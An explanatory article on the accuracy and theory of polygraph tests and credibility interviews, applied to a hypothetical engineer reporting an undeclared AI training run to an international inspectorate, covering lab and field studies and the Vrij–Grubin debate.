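# Polygraph tests and credibility interviews for defectors, informants and AI insiders

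## Insider reports and how detection accuracy is measured

Lie detection means judging from someone's words, behaviour or bodily responses whether they believe what they are saying. Investigators watch and listen, ask questions that a liar should find hard to answer, or use a polygraph, which records breathing, sweating, heart rate and blood pressure while the person answers. Police use these methods mostly on suspects. Intelligence services and regulators face the same problem with insiders, people such as defectors, informants and employees who report on an organisation or state they know from the inside. Outsiders often can't immediately check what an insider reports, so the investigator wants to know at least whether the insider is lying.

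Suppose several states and AI developers have agreed to declare every large training run (the long computation that produces a new AI model), and an international inspectorate, which so far exists only in proposals, checks whether they comply. The inspectorate receives a message from abroad, signed with a false name. The writer says she is an engineer at one of the developers and that the company is carrying out a large undeclared training run at a site she names.

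If there is no such run, a rival company or a hostile state may have written her report and coached her, perhaps to provoke an inspection of a competitor or to see how the inspectors respond to a tip. She may have invented the run for reasons of her own, such as a grudge or a hope of asylum, or greatly exaggerated a modest one. Or she may be honestly mistaken, having seen machine use and power consumption rise and assumed the company was training a model when it was serving an existing one to its customers.

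Lie detection can help with planted and invented reports, but not with honest mistakes, because an engineer who makes one believes the report is true. The definition of deception in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) reflects this limit by covering only acts meant to create a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. The paper also excludes studies of false memories unless participants knowingly presented imagined events as real. In practice, intentional and unintentional fabrications are often very difficult to tell apart, according to Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar*.

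In this case, a report's truth can differ from its source's honesty in two further ways. A sponsor can plant a false report by showing forged documents to a sincere engineer, who takes them to the inspectors and would pass even a perfect lie detector. An engineer who reports a real undeclared training run, meanwhile, is lying about at least her name.

### Judging without aids

The cheapest method is to talk to the engineer and form an opinion. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without special training or equipment. In a typical experiment, about forty judges assessed sixteen short statements from strangers, usually half of them lies. The judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They recognised 47 percent of the lies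 and 61 percent of the truths, partly because they called about 56 percent of all statements true.

Few groups of judges score far above that average. Of the 292 groups whose percentage scores Bond and DePaulo collected, fewer than one in seven passed 60 percent, and the best reached 73 percent. Scores varied most among the small groups and less as the number of judgments grew, as expected from chance.

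Professional experience does not help much either. In 19 studies, people whose work exposes them to lies (police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors) assessed the same statements as laypeople and did no better. Across the wider literature, these professionals scored under 55 percent and were somewhat more inclined to disbelieve than laypeople. Bond and DePaulo later looked for gifted individuals whom the averages might hide. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best individual scores, around 75 percent, were no higher than the best scores that guessing would have produced.

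Liars who had time to prepare were slightly harder to catch, which gives a coached source a small advantage. People with a strong motive to be believed looked less honest to the judges whether or not they were lying, which could count against an honest engineer with a great deal to lose. Judges did worst when they had only silent video. Their scores from written transcripts did not differ significantly from their scores with sound and picture together, so an inspector loses little by not seeing the engineer's face.

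In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Hartwig and Bond concluded that people detect lies poorly mainly because the cues differ too little between liars and truth tellers. They also concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong cues, contrary to an older explanation.

In 2014, Hartwig and Bond analyzed how much information messages contain for telling lies from truths. They gathered 144 samples, totaling 26,866 messages. For each sample, researchers had scored several features of each message (what the speaker said, how the voice sounded, how the speaker moved) and then fitted a formula that best separated the lies from the truths. Such formulas look more accurate than they are because the analyst already knows which messages are lies when fitting them. After correcting for this, Hartwig and Bond estimated that the formulas would classify new statements with about 68 percent accuracy.

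An interviewer is unlikely to match that figure. The method needs many statements, made in similar circumstances, that the researcher already knows to be true or false, and no one has such a collection for engineers reporting training runs. The 68 percent does give a rough idea of how much ordinary behaviour reveals when the interviewer takes no special steps to draw out differences between liars and truth-tellers.

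There is little evidence that lies with serious consequences are easier to detect than the trivial lies students tell in experiments. Critics of this line of research argue that they should be, because the students have no reason to be nervous. Bond and DePaulo found a small effect of this kind in experiments that varied the speakers' motivation, but it disappeared when they compared studies across the literature. Hartwig and Bond found no significant difference between highly motivated lies and others, although only 16 of their 144 samples fell into the highly motivated group.

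Polygraph examiners judge truthfulness for a living. Honts, Forrest and Stepanescu, writing in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019), showed 83 practising examiners videos of eight confessions by young prisoners, four true and four false. The examiners had no polygraph charts. They were right 54.7 percent of the time, believing 62 percent of the true confessions and 52 percent of the false ones, and did not differ significantly from college students who had watched the same videos. Their confidence averaged 4.8 on a scale of 7 and was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

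Honts and colleagues concluded that a confession containing only what the public or the interrogators already knew deserves great suspicion until someone confirms it independently. This applies to engineers as well as prisoners.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Every accuracy figure so far has been a percentage of correct answers, but reporting a test's accuracy properly takes at least two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of liars whom the test classifies as liars, and the false positive rate is the share of truthful people whom it classifies as liars. For Bond and DePaulo's unaided judges, these are 47 and 39 percent.

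The two numbers move together because almost any test yields a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as lying. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review by a committee of American scientists, calculates both numbers for a hypothetical test of fixed quality at a lenient, a balanced and a suspicious threshold. The table applies those rates to 100 liars and 100 truth tellers and includes the unaided judges for comparison.

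| | Liars called liars (of 100) | Truth tellers called liars (of 100) | Correct calls (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judges | 47 | 39 | 108 |
| Test, lenient threshold | 50 | 12 | 138 |
| Test, balanced threshold | 72.5 | 27.5 | 145 |
| Test, suspicious threshold | 88 | 50 | 138 |

The lenient and suspicious thresholds both give correct results 69 percent of the time, but they would lead an inspectorate to make different errors. The lenient threshold would accept half of the liars and turn away 12 percent of the honest engineers, while the suspicious one would stop most of the liars but turn away half of the honest engineers. The choice depends on which error is worse, which the test cannot determine.

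Examiners also differ in how readily they judge someone guilty. The National Research Council describes a laboratory mock crime study by Szucko and Kleinmuntz, in which some volunteers committed a staged offence and others did not. Six experienced interpreters read the same 30 polygraph charts and rated their confidence in each person's guilt on an eight-step scale. If they had all called people guilty from the same step upwards, the false positive rate would have ranged from 27 percent for the most cautious interpreter to 76 percent for the least cautious.

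Comparing tests fairly requires a measure that does not depend on the threshold, such as the accuracy index, A. A is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It is also the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth teller. Guessing gives an A of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.0. The hypothetical test in the table has an A of 0.8.

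Researchers also report effect sizes, usually as d, which is the difference between the average scores of liars and truth tellers in standard deviations. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d converts directly into the other measures:

A = Φ(d/√2)

best percentage correct on an even mix of liars and truth tellers = Φ(d/2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Hartwig and Bond's formulas separate lies from truths by a d of 0.93, which gives an A of about 0.74 and 68 percent correct. For unaided judges the comparable figure is 0.24, so A is about 0.57. (Bond and DePaulo also quote a d of about 0.40 for the same judges. That figure takes as its unit the spread among judges, who differ little from one another, and it cannot go into these formulas.)

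The percentage of correct answers also depends on the base rate, the share of liars among the people tested. The National Research Council imagines 10,000 employees of a weapons laboratory, ten of them spies, who take a test with an A of 0.9, higher than the A in the table. If the threshold is set so that few people fail, the test is right about 99.5 percent of the employees, but eight of the ten spies pass. Clearing everybody without a test would be right about 99.9 percent of them.

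Unaided judges show a milder version of the same effect. Bond and DePaulo estimate that, with no change in skill, they would be right about 60 percent of the time if almost nobody lied and about 48 percent if almost everybody did. Most experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths, so the familiar 54 percent applies when half of all statements are false. Nobody knows what share of the reports reaching an AI inspectorate would be false. How much a result should change an inspector's opinion depends on that share and on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the result occurs among liars than among truth tellers.

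Polygraph examiners can also look accurate by scoring every difficult test as inconclusive and leaving those tests out of the count. In nine datasets from US Department of Defense screening studies, the share of tests without a verdict ranged from zero to 50 percent.

The accuracy index avoids these distortions, but like every other measure it requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who lied, and agreement on what the lie was about. Polygraph screening at the US Department of Energy shows how, without that agreement, the same results can be counted in opposite ways. Of the first 2,000 employees screened for espionage and similar acts, 85 gave suspicious responses, and the department cleared all 85 after they admitted minor security lapses. Some officials counted these cases as successes, but if the test was meant to detect spies, they were false positives. People repeatedly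 told the committee that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed some minor lapse, so questioning the employees who passed might have drawn out just as many admissions.

### From suspects to insiders

Research on lie detection has a gap that matters a good deal for the engineer, who is accusing somebody else. In many laboratory studies, people lie about their opinions or feelings, or about events they saw or took part in. The studies closest to real investigations mostly concern suspects who deny something they did themselves.

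Hartwig and Bond's collection gives some sense of the imbalance, since most of the liars in its 16 highly motivated samples were covering up a crime and only a few were making false allegations of sexual abuse. The allegations most resemble a false insider report, but Hartwig and Bond did not analyse them separately. They found that lies were about equally detectable whether or not the speakers were students, in monologues or interviews, and with or without strong emotion. That is a reason to expect the results to apply to insiders to some extent, but this is still a guess because they did not compare lies about oneself with lies about others.

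The insider's case may also be harder. A suspect generally knows whether she took the money, so a false denial is a lie. The engineer has pieced her claim together from what she saw and heard at work, so she could easily be sincere but mistaken. Her claim is also harder to check. An experimenter who stages a theft knows who the thief is, but the inspectorate would have to inspect the site to learn whether the engineer was right, and her report is supposed to help it decide whether to inspect.

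The findings on suspects should apply best when the inspector asks about the engineer's own conduct, with questions such as "Did anyone ask you to send this report?" or "Have you worked at this site?" A coached source would have to lie about herself in answering both, much as a guilty suspect does. The findings should apply less well to a question like "Is there an undeclared training run?", because an engineer can answer it honestly and still be wrong.

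## How polygraph tests work and the theory behind them

A polygraph measures breathing with tubes around the chest and abdomen, sweating with electrodes on two fingers, and heart rate and blood pressure with a cuff on the upper arm. None of these recordings shows a lie directly, so examiners infer lying by comparing a person's reactions to different yes-or-no questions. The result therefore depends heavily on which questions they ask.

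In *The Polygraph*, a debate published by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, the psychologist Aldert Vrij and the forensic psychiatrist Don Grubin agree that the instrument measures physiological responses well but disagree about the tests that use it. Vrij has spent decades developing ways to detect lies from what people say, and Grubin led the introduction of polygraph testing for sex offenders in Britain.

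### An examination from start to finish

Suppose the engineer agrees to meet an examiner, which already means giving up some of her anonymity. She first has a pre-test interview, which lasts from half an hour to two hours or more, according to the National Research Council. The examiner obtains her consent, explains the instrument, and goes over every question and her answers with her before the recording starts, so that no question should surprise her later. The examiner also uses the interview to choose some of the questions and to put her in the right frame of mind.

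Some examiners add a demonstration to convince the examinee that the instrument will detect any lie she tells. She chooses a number between three and seven and denies having chosen each number in turn. The examiner then shows her that the instrument detected the lie. In some of these demonstrations, the examiner deceives her.

Then the examiner inflates the cuff and asks the questions, which takes four to seven minutes. After letting her rest, the examiner repeats the process. Each run produces a chart. People differ so much in how strongly they react that the size of one reaction means nothing by itself. The examiner therefore compares her reaction to each question about the case with her reaction to other questions. In the common scoring system, the examiner rates each comparison on a seven-point scale, separately for breathing, sweating and circulation, and adds up the ratings. The examiner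 then compares the total with a threshold fixed in advance to get a result. The National Research Council reported in 2003 that the possible results at the US Department of Energy were "significant response", "no significant response" and "no opinion", and that three more examiners checked the charts.

If one question stands out, the examiner tells the examinee that she seems to have a problem with that topic and asks why. She may have misunderstood the question, in which case the examiner explains it and runs another chart, or she may admit something. Because of these exchanges, the National Research Council calls it misleading to treat the examination as a purely physiological measurement. The Department of Energy's examinations took about two and a half hours when nothing needed resolving and longer when something did.

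### Comparison questions for the engineer

The oldest type of test compares questions about the case with bland ones such as "Is today Monday?" An honest person may well find an accusation more alarming than a bland question, and even Grubin thinks examiners should drop this format. The comparison question test, now the most widely used, replaces the bland questions with broad ones about past misconduct that should worry an honest person too.

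Examiners have a routine for insiders. The National Center for Credibility Assessment's *Test Question Construction* (2011), a training text for US government examiners, allows questions that an informant or witness answers with "Yes", because the examiner is checking an account she has already given. Questions about the case should be short, cover one issue each, name an act and avoid legal or emotive words. They should not ask about intentions or perceptions. All the case questions in one series must take the same answer, so the engineer would need two series, one about a possible sponsor and one about her evidence. Questions for her, modelled on that text, might look like this:

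| Type of question | Example | Her answer | Scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Are the lights on in this room? | Yes | No |
| Introduction to the case | Regarding your report about that site, do you intend to answer each question truthfully? | Yes | No |
| Comparison | Before this year, did you ever lie about anything important? | No | Yes |
| Case question, sponsor series | Did anyone ask you to send that report? | No | Yes |
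| Case question, evidence series | Did you see any of that run's records? | Yes | Yes |

If the engineer is honest, she tells the truth about the report but probably lies when she denies ever having lied about anything important, so the comparison question should bother her more. If a rival company sent her, she lies in answer to both questions, but she should react more strongly to the one about the report because it is the greater threat. The examiner treats a stronger reaction to the case questions as a sign of lying and a stronger reaction to the comparison questions as a sign of honesty.

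The engineer signed her message with a false name, and the words "before this year" exclude that lie from the comparison question. Without them, the question would cover part of the case itself, which the National Center for Credibility Assessment warns would invalidate the whole examination. No wording of the evidence series would detect an honest misreading of the records.

### Misleading the honest examinee

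A comparison question works only if an honest person takes it seriously and answers "No". According to Vrij, examiners achieve this with suspects by letting them believe that admitting to past misconduct would make them look guilty of the crime. The National Center for Credibility Assessment tells examiners to present the case and the "background issues" as equally important and never to reveal that there are different types of question. If the examinee admits to something, the examiner adds "other than what you told me" to the start of the question so that the examinee can still answer "No".

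Comparison questions are there to protect honest people, so the examiner has to mislead honest people in particular. According to Vrij, the British Psychological Society opposed polygraph testing because of this deception.

Grubin replies in the CREST debate that the society misunderstood the test. In his view, the comparison question has to make the person do mental work, and it doesn't matter whether she lies. He mentions a study whose comparison question was whether there is something odd about the colour blue. Examiners can also use a directed lie, in which they openly tell the engineer to answer "No" to a question such as whether she has ever told even one lie. This removes the pretence about her answer. It also lets examiners ask everyone the same questions, which is hard when each examiner has to find a lie that suits the person.

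In principle, directed lies answer most of the objection. But the examiner still has to make a trivial question feel important, and may still stage a demonstration. The procedure is also public, because AntiPolygraph.org, a campaign site, hosts the training text. A coached source can learn from it which questions count. An honest engineer who has read it has less reason to worry about the comparison questions, so by the test's own logic she is more likely to fail.

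### Looking for recognition

The concealed information test, which the psychologist David Lykken developed in the 1950s, checks whether a person recognises a detail that only someone involved would know. It does not require the examiner to deceive the person. Vrij calls it the best polygraph test available.

Suppose a friendly government tells the inspectorate that an agent of a rival company met one of the developer's engineers in Lisbon and paid her. The engineer denies this. The examiner asks where the meeting took place and reads out six cities, including Lisbon, and she says "No" to each. If she was there, she should react more strongly to Lisbon than to the other five because it means something to her. Psychologists call this an orienting response, the reflex that makes people turn when they hear their own name across a noisy party.

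If she was never there, no city should stand out to her, and she will react most to Lisbon by chance 1 time in 6. The examiner then asks how the money reached her, again with six options. The chance that an innocent person reacts most to the right answer both times is 1/6 × 1/6, or 1 in 36. The National Research Council gives a longer example with five questions and five options each, where the chance is 1 in 3,125.

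These odds assume that every option looks equally plausible to an innocent person and that her reactions to different questions are independent. The first assumption fails if the engineer has a sister in Lisbon. The committee gives the example of a man who owns an unregistered pistol and might react to various questions about handguns in a murder case he had nothing to do with.

Requiring people to react most strongly to the right answer on both questions also lets more guilty people through. If someone who knows the right answer reacts most strongly to it 80 percent of the time, she would do so on both questions only 64 percent of the time.

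This test is useless for most of what an insider reports, though, because it detects knowledge that a person denies having, and the engineer claims to know about the site. It would only show that she recognises the details, and a well-briefed planted source would recognise them too. An inspector can instead ask her which building holds the machines and who approved the run, and then check her answers.

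The remaining case is a hidden tie to a sponsor. Even there, the inspectorate must already know at least two details of the tie that an innocent engineer could not have learned from the news, colleagues or an earlier interview. An inspectorate that knows this much has good reason to doubt the engineer before testing her.

When examiners don't know the answer, they can use a searching test. They read out a list, say of companies and states that might have sent the engineer, and look for the name that draws the strongest reaction. But she no longer has the protection of the 1-in-6 odds, because everyone reacts most strongly to something. An honest engineer may react most to the state she is most afraid of. The result could suggest where to look next, but it would be a mistake to read more into it.

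### Screening without an allegation

Government agencies also use polygraph tests to screen people who have not been accused of anything, such as job applicants and staff with access to secrets. The Department of Energy's screening test asked whether employees had committed sabotage against the United States or had any unauthorised foreign contact. The examiner cannot use the concealed information test because there is no specific event to ask about, so responses to these questions are compared with responses to comparison questions, as before.

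The National Research Council considers asking general screening questions a different task from asking about a known incident. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear true answer, but the answer to "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorised person?" depends on what counts as revealing it. An employee may therefore believe she is lying when her answer is strictly true, or believe she is telling the truth when it is false. The committee also thought that guilty people probably react less to a question that names only a general category than to one that describes what they did.

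Grubin disputes that screening questions are vague, because examiners can ask specifically whether someone has handed secrets to the Russians. He says the weakness is that screening collects less data on each issue. A test about one incident may ask three questions three times each, which gives nine reactions, while a screening test on three issues gives three reactions on each. Covering more issues also gives an honest person more chances to fail. If she had a 10 percent chance of wrongly reacting to each of three separate issues, she would react to at least one of them 27 percent of the time.

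Vrij answers that concrete questions have a similar problem. The examiner doesn't know what the person has done, so someone can truthfully deny everything on the list and still be hiding something else. Both men accept that screening is the less accurate use of the polygraph.

The engineer's case starts with a specific report, so it is closer to an investigation than to screening, as long as the examiner asks about that report. A question such as "Have you ever misled an inspector?" would make it more like screening. A developer that screened its own staff would create a different danger, because the honest engineer who wrote to the inspectorate would have good reason to react when asked whether she had disclosed confidential information to outsiders.

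### Can anything other than lying produce the same chart?

A polygraph chart can reveal a lie only if lying puts people in a particular state of mind, that state changes the body in ways the instrument records, and the scoring picks out those changes. The test also requires that nothing else in the examination cause the same changes. The National Research Council concluded in 2003 that this last condition is not met, because no bodily response is unique to lying.

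The committee reviewed the theories offered in support of the comparison question test. One is that liars react because they fear punishment if they fail, but an honest person who expects a false accusation has the same fear. Another is that a question about a crime revives the emotion the culprit felt while committing it. A victim or an innocent witness may also feel a strong emotion, and may react more than someone telling a trivial lie. A third is that the reaction comes from a conflict between the habit of telling the truth and the wish to conceal it, but an honest person who feels harassed by the examiner's persistence may also be in conflict. The committee found no study that had tested these theories against each other.

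The committee also drew on research about stigma. In experiments, people from socially devalued groups, and people dealing with them, showed heart and blood pressure patterns typical of threat while they worked on demanding tasks. The setting, with its consent forms, sensors and recording rooms, looked much like a polygraph examination, although nobody had asked these volunteers to lie. The committee inferred that stigma could make honest people fail, but it didn't show how often this happens. The rest of its argument also identifies ways the test could go wrong without measuring them.

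Still, the argument applies strongly to insiders. The committee's list of invisible stigmas includes having been suspected of espionage, as many defectors will have been. The engineer has probably broken a confidentiality agreement and may face dismissal or prosecution. When the examiner asks whether anyone told her to send the report, she has good reason to be afraid even if the answer is no.

The examiner's own beliefs may also cause a person to fail. Vrij cites research in which examiners who believed someone guilty put more stress on the case questions, and the person became more likely to fail. Grubin had cited in the test's favour that O. J. Simpson, the American football star tried for murdering his former wife, badly failed two comparison question tests. Vrij answered that most people already thought Simpson guilty, so he could be expected to fail whether or not he was. Grubin accepts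 that bias occurs and blames bad practice, which his programme tries to catch through supervision. An inspector who already suspects that a report was planted would need the same supervision.

### Salience, memory and "it works"

Grubin defends the polygraph but says it records responses linked to mental effort and to memories of one's own life, rather than detecting lies. In his account, people respond more strongly to things they have lived through than to mere accusations. In CREST's *Risk Assessment and Polygraph Testing* he grants that such arousal is not specific to lying. The long pre-test interview is meant to focus attention on a few case questions, so that in this setting a deceptive answer causes the reaction.

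Vrij objects that Grubin uses the theory behind the concealed information test to explain a different test. The National Research Council had made a similar objection years earlier, when the Defense Department's polygraph institute used the orienting response to justify a screening test. If recognition drove the reactions, examiners should not go through the questions beforehand, because familiarity dulls the response. They should also make the comparison questions bland, but in practice they try to make them disturbing. These points weaken Grubin's appeal to orienting more than his appeal to mental effort. Neither answers the Council's main worry, which is that if the test picks up whatever matters to a person, it may also pick up an innocent person's reaction to a false accusation.

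When applied to an insider, the memory part of the theory may even predict the wrong result. In a theft case, only a guilty suspect remembers the crime. But when the engineer is asked to confirm her account, she remembers seeing the records only if she is honest. If memories of real experience cause the strong reaction, the honest engineer would react more to "Did you see any of that run's records?" and look like the liar. The effort of lying would have the opposite effect, and nothing in the theory establishes which effect is larger. Questions about a sponsor avoid this problem because the liar is the one who remembers something and denies it.

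Another defense of the test is that it doesn't need a theory. Vrij attributes this view to Charles Honts, a leading researcher on the comparison question test, and sums it up as "It works, so who cares if we can't explain why?" Vrij compares this to using airport scanners that nobody understands, so nobody knows which dangerous materials they miss.

Honts has a point where direct evidence exists. If a test reliably separated liars from truth tellers among people like the engineer, in situations like hers, an inspectorate could use it without knowing why it worked. Without such evidence, anyone relying on the test has to argue that results from other people carry over, and that requires a theory of what the test measures. The National Research Council made this argument about spies and terrorists, whom researchers cannot easily recruit for experiments. It applies at least as well to insiders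 who accuse others.

### Should examiners test informants at all?

*Use of Polygraph Examinations in the Department of Justice*, a report by the department's Office of the Inspector General, counted 24 US federal agencies with polygraph programmes in July 2006 and listed the vetting of foreign sources among their uses. Grubin would like British police to consider polygraph tests when deciding whether to accept an informant's account. He believes the prospect of a test encourages informants to be honest, though he admits that the evidence is anecdotal and that agencies are protective of any data they have.

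In the CREST debate, Grubin asked Vrij whether he would accept a polygraph test for an informant who claims there is a bomb at Victoria Station, since the question concerns a specific incident. Vrij thought the test would harm the relationship between the informant and his handler. Grubin replied that nobody has shown such harm, and that 95 percent of the staff managing offenders in his studies saw no damage to their relationships. But those offenders had been convicted, and have far less freedom to walk away than an engineer writing from abroad. An informant could also be honestly mistaken about the bomb, so an examiner would do better to ask whether he saw it himself, or who told him about it.

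Grubin also argues that examinations produce admissions, regardless of how accurate the charts are. In an early comparison of British probation areas, offenders who volunteered for polygraph tests made about five times as many new disclosures relevant to their supervision as offenders in areas without tests. Vrij accepts that disclosures increase, but points out that the polygraph came last, after the interviews, and that whatever comes last tends to bring out something new. He also doubts that the admissions are always true or complete, since a person who has failed the test may admit something minor to satisfy the examiner.

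The value of an insider's admission depends on whether anyone can check it. If the engineer says after a failed test that a man from a rival company gave her the documents, the inspectorate can look for the man, and whether the chart was right hardly matters. If she says only that she may have exaggerated, the inspectorate can't tell whether it has exposed a false report or worn down an honest witness.

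## Polygraph accuracy in laboratory and field studies

Researchers measure the accuracy of polygraph tests in two ways. In laboratories they run mock crime studies with volunteers, so they know for certain who is lying, but the volunteers have little to lose. In field studies they compare the charts from police cases with what came out later, usually through a confession. The suspects in these cases have a great deal to lose, but researchers often can't be sure which of them were guilty.

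In nearly all of this research, people answered for their own conduct, so the results should apply best to questions about the engineer's own.

### Laboratory results

The National Research Council's committee examined 194 studies and found 57 that met minimal scientific standards and gave usable figures. Fifty of these were laboratory studies, which covered 3,099 examinations in 52 datasets. Most of the volunteers were students, military trainees or people recruited through employment agencies. Few had taken a polygraph test before, and none had training in how to defeat one.

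The median accuracy index was 0.86, and the middle half of the datasets ranged from 0.81 to 0.91. If the scores follow bell curves, a test with an index of 0.86 correctly classifies at most about 78 percent of an even mix of liars and truth tellers. Unaided judges get 54 percent right, so the polygraph clearly outperforms them in the laboratory. The committee thought neither chance nor flawed study designs could explain a result this far above guessing.

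Results also varied widely between studies. Among studies whose threshold wrongly failed about 10 percent of truthful people, sensitivity ranged from 43 to 100 percent. Among those that wrongly failed about 30 percent, it ranged from 64 to 100 percent. Half of the datasets had 48 or fewer volunteers, so chance accounts for some of this variation, but the committee judged the differences too large for chance alone. It found little explanation in the type of test, the quality of the research, the source of funding or the date. Newer studies reported, if anything, slightly lower accuracy. An inspectorate that hired an examiner would therefore not know whether to expect accuracy closer to that of the best studies or the worst.

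The concealed information test had a slightly higher median index than the comparison question test (0.88 over 13 datasets, against 0.85 over 37), but the difference was not statistically significant. Investigators can rarely use the concealed information test. Even in Japan, the only country whose police rely on it widely, examiners give about 5,000 of these tests a year. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, compare that number with the 817,338 criminal acts investigated there in 2018, a ratio of 0.6 percent. They add that the test has missed many guilty people in real cases.

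Only one of the laboratory studies had consequences that would matter to the volunteers after they left the room, and it was too small to be useful. An earlier review of 14 studies counted a five-dollar bonus as a strong incentive. The committee could not say whether higher stakes would make the test more or less accurate, because they may alarm honest people as much as liars.

### Police cases

Seven field studies, covering 582 tests, met the standards of the National Research Council's committee. Their accuracy indexes ranged from 0.711 to 0.999, with a median of 0.89, which is statistically indistinguishable from the laboratory figure. Despite this agreement, the committee thought both the laboratory and field results were probably too high.

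On this view, the laboratory figure is too high because the testing conditions are ideal. The examiners are skilled, the equipment is in good order, and each volunteer knows exactly what he did and takes the test soon afterward. The committee compared this with medicine, where tests seldom perform as well in general use as in their first trials. Those trials compare people who are clearly ill with people who are clearly well, while ordinary practice includes mild cases and patients with several illnesses at once.

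Field studies can include only solved cases, and the polygraph result may have helped solve them. Examiners also usually know something about the case before the test. The committee concluded that the range from 0.81 to 0.91 overstates accuracy in practice by an amount that nobody can calculate. It said that no one should count on an index of 0.90 or more, and many of its members would have set the limit considerably lower.

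The committee described a better study, in which some examiners would unknowingly see the recordings of a different person who was listening to the same questions in another room. If these examiners did as well as those who saw the right person's recordings, the recordings would be adding nothing to the interview. The committee found no field experiment of any kind. It understood that agencies might be reluctant to run one because they believe in the test and might think it unethical to withhold real results from an examiner.

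### Why confessions make the test look better

In 1991, William Iacono, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota and a leading critic of the comparison question test, published an example of how badly a field study can go wrong. In it, police investigate 800 crimes with a test no better than tossing a coin. Each crime has one guilty and one innocent suspect, and the police are equally likely to start with either. If the first suspect fails, they question him and never test the other. If he passes, they test the other. One in five of the guilty people who fail confesses, and nobody else does. A researcher later collects the charts from every case that a confession settled.

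| What happens | Crimes | Confessions | Charts that reach the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspect goes first and fails | 200 | 40 | 40 guilty, all failed |
| Guilty suspect goes first and passes | 200 | 0 | None |
| Innocent suspect goes first and fails | 200 | 0 | None |
| Innocent suspect passes, then guilty suspect fails | 100 | 20 | 20 guilty, all failed; 20 innocent, all passed |
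| Innocent suspect passes, then guilty suspect passes | 100 | 0 | None |

The police have produced 1,200 charts, of which 600 are wrong. The researcher sees 80 charts, and all of them are right.

The National Research Council gives a milder example. Suppose the test really catches two thirds of guilty suspects, and 30 percent of those who fail confess, compared with 10 percent of those who pass. Out of 300 guilty suspects, 60 confess after failing and 10 after passing. A study of the confessed cases would report that the test caught 60 out of 70, or 86 percent. In general, if the true sensitivity is S and guilty people who fail are k times as likely to confess as guilty people who pass, then

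apparent sensitivity = kS / (kS + 1 − S)

When a field study uses confessions to identify liars, a test that catches 80 percent of all liars appears to catch 92 percent if liars who fail are three times as likely to confess as liars who pass. In Iacono's example, no one who passes ever confesses, so the apparent sensitivity is 100 percent however poor the test is.

Honts and Steven Thurber replied in the American Polygraph Association's journal in 2019. They argued that Iacono had chosen his assumptions to reach the result he wanted. In their experience, police usually test every suspect, whatever the first result. Guilty people who pass sometimes confess later, when new evidence turns up or as part of a plea bargain. Confession rates also vary widely, and one US Defense Department programme reported relevant admissions after more than 90 percent of failed tests.

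The rule about stopping after the first failure matters. If the police tested both suspects every time and questioned whoever failed, half the innocent people in the confessed cases would have failed, and the researcher would notice. But all the guilty people in the study would have failed too, so the test would still seem to catch every liar. Iacono later published versions of the example in which the police test everyone.

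Honts and Thurber also cite a 1996 study by Honts, which found the test equally accurate in cases that rested on confessions and in cases that rested on physical evidence or witnesses. This is the most direct answer to Iacono, although it is one study by one of the test's defenders. They also cite a review of 215 wrongful convictions in which polygraph tests had played some part. Before trial, 44 innocent people had passed a test and 23 had failed one. Honts and Thurber point out that a coin toss would have failed about half of them, but 23 out of 67 is still a failure rate of 34 percent among innocent people. This rate is hard to interpret, because passing a test may have kept other innocent people from being convicted, and may also have helped some of the convicted get their cases reopened.

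Honts and Thurber set out to refute the claim that the test is no better than chance, but Iacono's argument does not depend on that claim. His example shows that a field study which depends on confessions could report high accuracy for a good test or a useless one, so the police can't use it to find out which they have. The American Polygraph Association's own reviewers concede part of this. Gougler, Nelson and colleagues included one study made up entirely of confessed cases in *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques* (2011). They remark that its nearly perfect reported accuracy fits the known concern about inflated estimates.

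An inspectorate could make the same mistake with its own records. Suppose it tests every insider and inspects a site only if the insider passes. Each time inspectors find an undeclared training run, the person who reported it will have passed. Honest engineers who failed will never appear in the records as mistakes, because nobody inspected the sites they named. After a few years the inspectorate might believe that its examiners never fail an honest source. To check, it would have to inspect some of the sites named by people who failed.

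### An estimate without confessions

In 2013 the polygraph researcher Avital Ginton proposed a way of estimating accuracy without finding out who was guilty. The method uses pairs of people. In its simplest form, an examiner tests two people who flatly contradict each other, so that one of them must be lying. If each test is right with probability p, and a mistake about one person has no bearing on the other, the examiner will call one a liar and the other truthful with probability

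p² + (1 − p)²

If exactly one person in each pair is lying, a test that is right 90 percent of the time would judge one person truthful and the other deceptive in 82 percent of pairs, and a coin toss would do so in 50 percent. The researcher counts these pairs and calculates the test's accuracy from their share.

Honts and colleagues compare Ginton's result with others by the correlation between the truth and the examiner's verdict, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for guessing. An inconclusive result lowers the correlation less than a mistake does. With equal numbers of liars and truth tellers, equal error rates for both and no inconclusive results, a correlation of r means that (1 + r)/2 of the verdicts are right. Ginton's correlation was 0.80, or about 90 percent right. A Chinese study of paired tests by Mao, Liang and Hu had a correlation of 0.72, and the average for all field studies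 was 0.71.

The formula assumes that errors on the two tests are independent. If the examiner scoring the second test knows that the first person failed, and leans even slightly towards passing the second, more pairs will split whether or not the test works. An examiner who always gave the second person the opposite verdict would split every pair, and the formula would give an accuracy of 100%.

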